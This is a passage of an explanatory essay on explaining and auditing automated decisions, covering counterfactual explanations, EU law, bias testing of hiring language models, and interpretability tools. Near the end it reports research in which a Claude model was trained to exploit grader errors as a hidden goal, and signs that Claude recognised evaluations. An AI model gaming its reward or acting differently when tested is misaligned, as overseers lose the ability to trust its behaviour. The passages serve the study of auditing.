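A counterfactual explanation describes what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without revealing how the model works. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him it would have offered the loan if he had earned £45,000.

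A computer can find such a statement by searching for the smallest change that is enough. In simplified form, it looks for an altered applicant x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \geq \text{cut-off}$$

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model's score, and d measures how far the altered data are from x. Income and years of credit history have different units, so Wachter and her colleagues divide each change by how much that variable typically varies between people. Their measure also favours changing a few variables over changing many slightly, which keeps the explanation short.

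A counterfactual can tell the applicant who fell 72 points short what would have got her the loan, which the four reasons could not. It can move a variable beyond the level of someone who just passes. Suppose she would gain 34 points by paying off nearly all her card debt, 20 by making no credit enquiries for a year and 18 by going two more years without a missed payment. These add up to 72, so the lender could tell her that these three changes would have been enough, with the other 27 variables left as they are. She also doesn't have to look for a change herself, which people in the restaurant experiment found much harder than predicting a choice.

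But a person can't always make a given change to the inputs. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan made this criticism in a 2020 paper on counterfactual explanations and lists of principal reasons. They also pointed out that changing one variable can change others. If the applicant uses her savings to pay off her cards, she may lose points for having less in the bank. If she takes a better-paid job, she resets the number of years in her current job. And if she waits two years, the lender may have a new model with a different cut-off.

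There are usually many counterfactuals to choose from. Another one for the same applicant might be earning £15,000 more and borrowing half as much. The smallest change according to the formula may not be the easiest for her, because the formula leaves out facts such as whether she has a rich relative or a job with no prospect of promotion. If the lender chooses, it can avoid mentioning variables that would embarrass it.

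A counterfactual also leaves out whatever doesn't need to change. If the lender takes 1.5 points from everyone in the applicant's postcode, she won't learn this from a letter about her card debt. She may follow the advice, get the loan and never find out that the rule was unfair to her.

### The ten-euro phone contract

European law has no equivalent of the four-reason guideline. The leading case is C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, to explain it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to do so, and the parties then disagreed about how much it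 had to disclose.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must give an explanation even if the calculation is complicated.

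The Court also suggested that it might be enough for the company to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left the Austrian court to decide whether it would be adequate in her case.

The judgment ties the explanation to its purpose, which is to let people understand an automated decision well enough to give their own view of it and contest it. Those are separate rights under the same regulation. CK might contest the decision by showing that one of the facts about her was wrong. Nearly everyone caught that kind of error in the lending experiment by Belton and colleagues. Seeing the exact rule didn't help participants challenge a wrongful refusal, which gives some support to the Court's view that handing over a formula doesn't explain a decision.

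The Court was deciding what a company owes a person who wants to contest one decision. A formula can still help someone looking for weaknesses in the whole model, as it helped the researchers in the apartment study.

### Oversight and explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with these two kinds of reader separately. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

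Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that the people who supervise it in use can understand its relevant capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't require a supervisor to follow the whole calculation or keep all its variables in mind. It might be enough for her to know, for example, that the model is unreliable for applicants with less than a year of credit history. But people in the apartment study followed a model's large mistakes even when they could read its two weights, so a supervisor who has this kind of information may not act on it.

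Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by a high-risk system's output the right to ask the organisation that used it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. "Main elements" is similar to Regulation B's "principal reasons", but the Act doesn't indicate how many there should be. The article also covers decisions based on the system's output in which a person had the final say. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right, so people in CK's position would still rely mainly on the data protection rules.

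Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply to credit scoring and similar uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Commission's original proposal also postponed the rules that define them. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86.

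### What an auditor needs instead

A refused applicant needs to check the facts the lender used in her case, see what counted against her most and find out what she could change. To check the facts, she needs the data behind the reasons more than she needs a longer list of reasons. She can't tell from a letter that lists "recent credit enquiries" that the lender counted nine when she made two. American law partly deals with this by giving her the right to get a free copy of the credit report the lender used and to dispute its contents.

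An auditor needs to know how the lender treats people in general, and even many accurate refusal letters may not show this. Suppose recent immigrants tend to score badly on all 26 minor variables in the 72-point example, which include years at the current address and the age of the oldest bank account. Each variable lowers a typical immigrant's score by 1.5 points, so none reaches the top four reasons. An auditor could read ten thousand refusal letters without seeing any sign of the 39 points that a typical immigrant loses on these variables combined.

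The letters also go only to people whom the lender refused or treated unfavourably, but an auditor has to compare a refusal with approved applications to judge whether it was unfair. Regulation B helps because it generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, along with the information they used and any reasons they gave.

Those records usually omit the facts an auditor most needs to detect discrimination. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is for loans to buy or refinance the borrower's main home, where the lender must request ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age, though the applicant can decline to answer. For other loans, an auditor may have to estimate these characteristics or collect them separately. The ban hinders deliberate discrimination by loan officers, but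 it also makes it harder to notice that an algorithm is treating one group worse.

Companies often want to keep their formulas secret. In CK's case, the Court ruled that if Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. An official could therefore receive the full formula while the applicant gets only a summary. But if the formula has thousands of weights, the official can't find its faults just by reading it.

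## How can an algorithm be audited when nobody can follow its rule?

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity that make algorithms hard to check. A company may keep its algorithm secret. The algorithm may be public, but in code that most people can't read. Or it may be a machine-learning model that even experts can't follow. A computer adjusts such a model's weights to fit past cases with a huge number of variables, and nothing in that process makes the result match the way people reason. A court can address the first kind by ordering a lender to disclose its model, and an auditor can address the second by hiring a programmer to read the code, but neither step removes the third.

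*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that reading source code is often not enough even for simpler software. Experts overlook faults in code they can read. Anyone could inspect OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the world's web traffic, but a serious fault called Heartbleed stayed in it for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. With machine learning, the code may contain only the instructions for fitting a model, while the lending rule is in the fitted weights.

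A behavioural test avoids these problems. The auditor feeds the system chosen inputs and studies the outputs without reading the rule. She still needs to know that she is testing the version the lender uses.

### Pairs that differ in one variable

Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model marks people down for their age. She can test this with matched pairs:

1. Take a realistic application and make a copy that differs only in the applicant's age, such as 35 in one and 65 in the other.
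2. Run both through the model and record the decisions.
3. Repeat this with many different applications, because age may interact with other variables.
4. Count the pairs in which the model approved only the younger applicant, and those in which it approved only the older one.

If the first count is much larger, age must be the cause, because nothing else differed. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls this kind of test the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, but warns that it is expensive in hiring. Someone has to write dozens of matched résumés for each type of job and repeat the test whenever the company retrains its model. Loan applications are easier to produce because most entries are numbers.

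The auditor can catch an interaction this way without understanding it. In the faulty loan rule, applicants lost points for cutting heavy card use only if they were newcomers with irregular incomes who wanted large loans, which is one of eight types of applicant. If all eight are equally common, 35 random pairs that differ in card use have a 99% chance of including that type. If the fault appeared only when ten yes-or-no variables all had particular values, she would need about 4,700 pairs for the same chance, which a computer could run quickly.

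Matched pairs can miss discrimination that works through other variables. If the model never uses age but deducts points for being retired, changing only the age won't change the score. The auditor could change both, but she would then have to decide whether being retired is a fair reason for a lower score.

### Fourteen models screen the same candidates

Economists have long tested employers with matched pairs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African American names.

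Gao, Jiang and Yan ran the same kind of test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They showed each model one candidate at a time, and it answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

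GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose only the white-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. McNemar's test checks whether two such counts, b and c, differ by more than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

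If neither kind of name had an advantage, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20, so 186 practically rules out chance.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no detectable gap. The other two favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, which would be significant in a single test but not after correcting for testing 14 models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku showed no detectable racial gap but favoured women by 5.8 points, so a model that passes an audit for one attribute may still fail for another.

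Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. The results for individual models are convincing, but the claim about generations is weaker because only one of the models predated 2024. They also tested the models with a simple instruction of their own, while an employer would use a finished product. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* describes one such product that removes personal information from résumés before scoring them. A test that changed only the names would probably find no bias in that product, even if its scores were unfair for other reasons.

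An average gap can also hide a lot of arbitrary treatment. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but its gap was only three points because most of those differences cancelled out. A candidate who loses an interview because of her name has a fair complaint even if someone else gains one for the same reason. Some of the differences may have been random, though, since commercial services don't always give the same answer twice.

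### Error rates by group

Matched pairs show whether a variable changes a decision, but not whether the decision was right. To check that, an auditor collects past decisions whose outcomes she knows, divides the people into groups and counts the mistakes in each group. She counts false alarms (people the model marked as risky who turned out fine) separately from misses, because they harm different people.

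In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica did this for COMPAS in Broward County. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk of rearrest in both groups. Both claims can be true at once, as this invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
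|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the model flags | 300 | 180 |
| Others the model flags | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the model flags 60% of reoffenders in each. But people in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as such people in group B. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't make all three measures equal across groups. The auditor has to decide which measure matters most, even if she understands the model perfectly.

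In lending, only approved applicants have a repayment record, so an auditor can count a lender's bad loans much more easily than the rejected applicants who would have repaid.

### Looking for the worst case

Averages can miss rare faults, so an auditor may also want to search for them. She starts with something that should never happen, such as a score that falls when an applicant uses less credit. A computer picks an applicant and tries small changes to the other variables, keeping any that bring the model closer to this failure, until no change helps. It then repeats this with other applicants, perhaps thousands of times. If the search succeeds, the auditor gets a specific applicant to examine, which is much easier than examining the model.

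If a computer search for faults finds none, the auditor can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the search missed them. Random testing is less efficient at finding faults, but a result with no failures is easier to interpret. If n random cases contain no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 cases, that limit is 0.1%. A lender with a million applications a year could still make up to 1,000 mistakes at that rate, and the calculation assumes that future applicants will resemble the test cases.

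### When there are too many groups

An algorithm with many variables is hard to test as well as hard to understand. An auditor who wants to compare approval rates across six attributes, such as age and region, with three possible values each, has 3^6 = 729 combinations to compare.

To compare two groups, she needs enough people in each to tell a real difference from luck. Suppose the true approval rates are 50% and 60%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people she needs in each group is

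$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.5(1-0.5)+0.6(1-0.6)\,]}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For 729 groups of equal size, she needs about 280,000 applicants. The table compares this with the number she needs when she looks at fewer attributes at a time.

| Attributes combined | Groups to test | Applicants needed | Expected false alarms |
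|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 1,155 | 1 |
| Two | 135 | 3,465 | 7 |
| Three | 540 | 10,395 | 27 |
| All six | 729 | 280,665 | 36 |

The last column assumes that the lender treats everyone alike and that the auditor runs one test per group at the 5% level. She can make false alarms rare by requiring stronger evidence for each group, but to keep the chance of even one false alarm among the 729 tests below 5%, she would need about 1,140 people per group, or 830,000 in all. She could instead retest only the flagged groups, using new applicants.

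Checking one attribute at a time requires far fewer applicants but can miss serious problems. If a lender approves 60% of young men and of older women but only 50% of older men and of young women, and the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 55% for men, women, young people and older people alike.

Real groups also vary greatly in size. If a group makes up one applicant in 10,000, the auditor needs 3.85 million applicants to get 385 from that group. An AI that could read the whole model in a second wouldn't remove this limit, because it wouldn't supply more applicants. The auditor could run artificial applicants through the model, but she would have to guess what typical members of each group are like, and she couldn't measure error rates because artificial applicants never repay or default.

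### Laws that require audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before employers use them, and again each year. The auditor divides the tool's selection rate for each group by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of one group and 40% of another, the first group's ratio is 0.75. Employers must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio for passing.

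The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and the about 14 groups formed by combining them. It doesn't have to cover age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable results but leaves small minorities unprotected.

When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found published audits for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it.

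From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment for hiring and credit-scoring systems, but the provider can usually carry it out itself. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether these companies comply with the Act's duties, including the duty to assess risks from their recommendation algorithms.

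None of these laws requires an auditor to follow every step of the algorithm. New York's calculation requires only records of whom the model selected, not access to the model.

### From 30 million features to a diagram

An auditor can list the variables in a loan application, but people can type almost anything into a language model. No set of tests can cover every possible input, so researchers have also tried to see what happens inside the model.

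Anthropic published one of the most detailed methods in 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to make an attribution graph, which is a map of the steps that lead a model from one prompt to one word of its answer. They build it as follows:

1. They train a more readable substitute for part of the model. It consists of internal features, units that often respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. These are different from the input variables that machine-learning researchers also call features. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million of them.
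2. They run a prompt and keep only the features that become active, which is around a hundred for each word or part of a word.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others. A short prompt can produce millions of these connections.
4. They remove whatever has little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features and other points in the graph by a factor of ten, while reducing the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.
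5. A researcher reads examples of text that activate each remaining feature, labels it and puts similar features into groups called supernodes.

After the fourth step, a graph still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as too much to interpret at once, so a fifth step is necessary.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The final diagram of how the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" had only a few boxes. "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features inside the original model with California ones, and it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut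 as well as reasoning in two steps.

The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

Some of the failures come from the method itself. The graphs don't show why a model uses information from one part of the text and not another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the graph linked the answer to features on the text next to "B", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

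The labels can also be wrong. The researchers could check their labels exactly for addition, and they found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled a feature as representing sums ending in 5 when it was really for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. A supernode's label also hides what the supernode combines, as the name of any chunk does.

### Having an AI read the graphs

One person would need 250 working days to read 1,000 graphs at two hours each. Researchers have since reduced that time by using other AI systems to do the labelling.

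*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B. Its program groups features that respond to the same words and have similar effects on the answer. One AI then writes a label for each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the label alone. The paper compares these labels with human ones for eight groups from questions like the one about Dallas. Predictions of what activates a group had an average correlation with the true values of 0.77 with AI labels and 0.78 with human labels. For predictions of how a group affects the answer, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.65. The program writes several labels for each group and keeps the one that scores best, which may explain part of the AI labels' lead on the second measure.

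A simpler method also works fairly well. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about five cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. On 100 questions that required a middle step, such as Texas in the Dallas question, the method found a group for that step in 97. It missed the step in two, and in the other the trimmed graph didn't contain the step.

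A real audit would probably succeed less often. The researchers knew which step to look for, but an auditor may not know what kind of fault a model has. GPT-5 mini was also given the question, and its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it could have predicted what the groups should be. Patel and colleagues did confirm that suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely. But when they tried the method on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show how the model was calculating.

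They also tried it without knowing what they would find. They produced graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten themselves. They found two worth reporting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features about rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, so the model seems to have been preparing to name a river.

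This saves a lot of time, but the researchers relied on GPT-5.4's judgement for the other 990 graphs. If they read 100 of those at random and found none interesting, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the 990 were interesting, which could still be nearly 30 graphs. Faster labelling also doesn't reveal anything the graphs leave out.

### AI auditors and their reports

An AI system can also run a whole investigation and report its conclusions. Researchers test such an investigator by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the investigator finds it. Anthropic, for example, trained a version of Claude to get high scores from the system that graded its answers, including by exploiting the grading system's errors. One error was scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and when someone asked this model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered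 "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found that features related to the errors were active in every conversation they examined, even conversations unrelated to the errors.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that an AI investigator identified this hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another AI combined the findings of many attempts.

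Even the higher figure means that a clean report is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an investigator would find it 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.58}{0.20 \times 0.58 + 0.80} \approx 13\%$$

With the 13% success rate, it falls only to 18%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that failing to find problems using their graphs would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

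A newer tool may help by translating the numbers inside a model at a given moment into ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. No answer key exists for such a translation, so a second AI tries to rebuild the numbers from the English alone, and the researchers train both AIs to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals. AI investigators with this tool were better at finding faults planted in a model than those without it.

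A good match shows that the text contains useful information, but not that every sentence in it is true. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the explanations can contain false claims, so an auditor should confirm each claim in some other way before reporting it. The check matters because a fluent paragraph is easy to believe and the reader can't compare it with the numbers.

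A person can still check an AI's report without redoing the investigation. To check a claim that a model prefers chocolate, she can ask the model for a hundred recipes and count how many include it. For a claim about what happens inside a model, she can have someone change the relevant features and see whether the behaviour changes. The model with the hidden goal also tended to add an unrequested rhyme after writing a poem. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features they thought caused this, the chance of it happening fell from about 48% to 12%.

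These checks can expose a false claim, but not an omission. To estimate how much an investigator misses, the auditor can plant some faults herself and count how many it finds. The estimate is useful only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, which she can't be sure of.

### Is tested behaviour enough?

One argument for requiring auditors to understand the rule is that tests show only how a system behaves while it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions only during them. A language model might also behave differently during a test. Dubach reports that on 26% of the problems in one set of coding tests, Anthropic's translation tool found signs that Claude recognised it was being evaluated. This doesn't prove that Claude behaved differently, but an auditor who saw only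 its answers might have missed those signs.

A model may also fail when circumstances change. A lending model that performs well while house prices are rising may fail when they drop, and tests on past applicants won't reveal this if prices rose throughout. Someone who can read the model might notice that it relies on the value of the applicant's home. Reading a model can also show an auditor where to test, as it did for the researchers who noticed that their apartment formula added $350,000 per bathroom.

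Auditors also have good reason to rely on tested behaviour. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully knowing how they work, trusting them because of long experience and careful trials. Lenders have never been able to inspect the rules in their loan officers' heads either. Reading a rule can even give false confidence, since the people who saw the apartment formula were worse at catching its biggest mistake.

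Some faults aren't visible in the rule. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code. Uneven policing, for example, distorts arrest counts. Even an auditor who understands the formula well needs data about people's lives to find such problems.

Tests are most convincing when an auditor can say in advance what a failure would look like and get enough cases similar to those the system will handle. This is often possible for a credit model, at least for large groups of applicants. It is much harder for a language model that answers questions on any subject. Understanding how the model works would be more valuable there, but current tools give only a partial view.

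For some properties, an auditor can rely on proof instead of testing, even if she can't follow the whole rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a summary of Kroll and colleagues' argument, recommends designing systems around invariants, which are facts that hold whatever the input. For example, a lender could build its model so that using less of a card limit never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. A computer can prove this for some kinds of model, and the proof covers every possible applicant, including those in groups too small to test. The auditor only has to understand the guarantee and have good reason to trust the proof. This doesn't work for properties that nobody can define precisely, such as never giving harmful medical advice.
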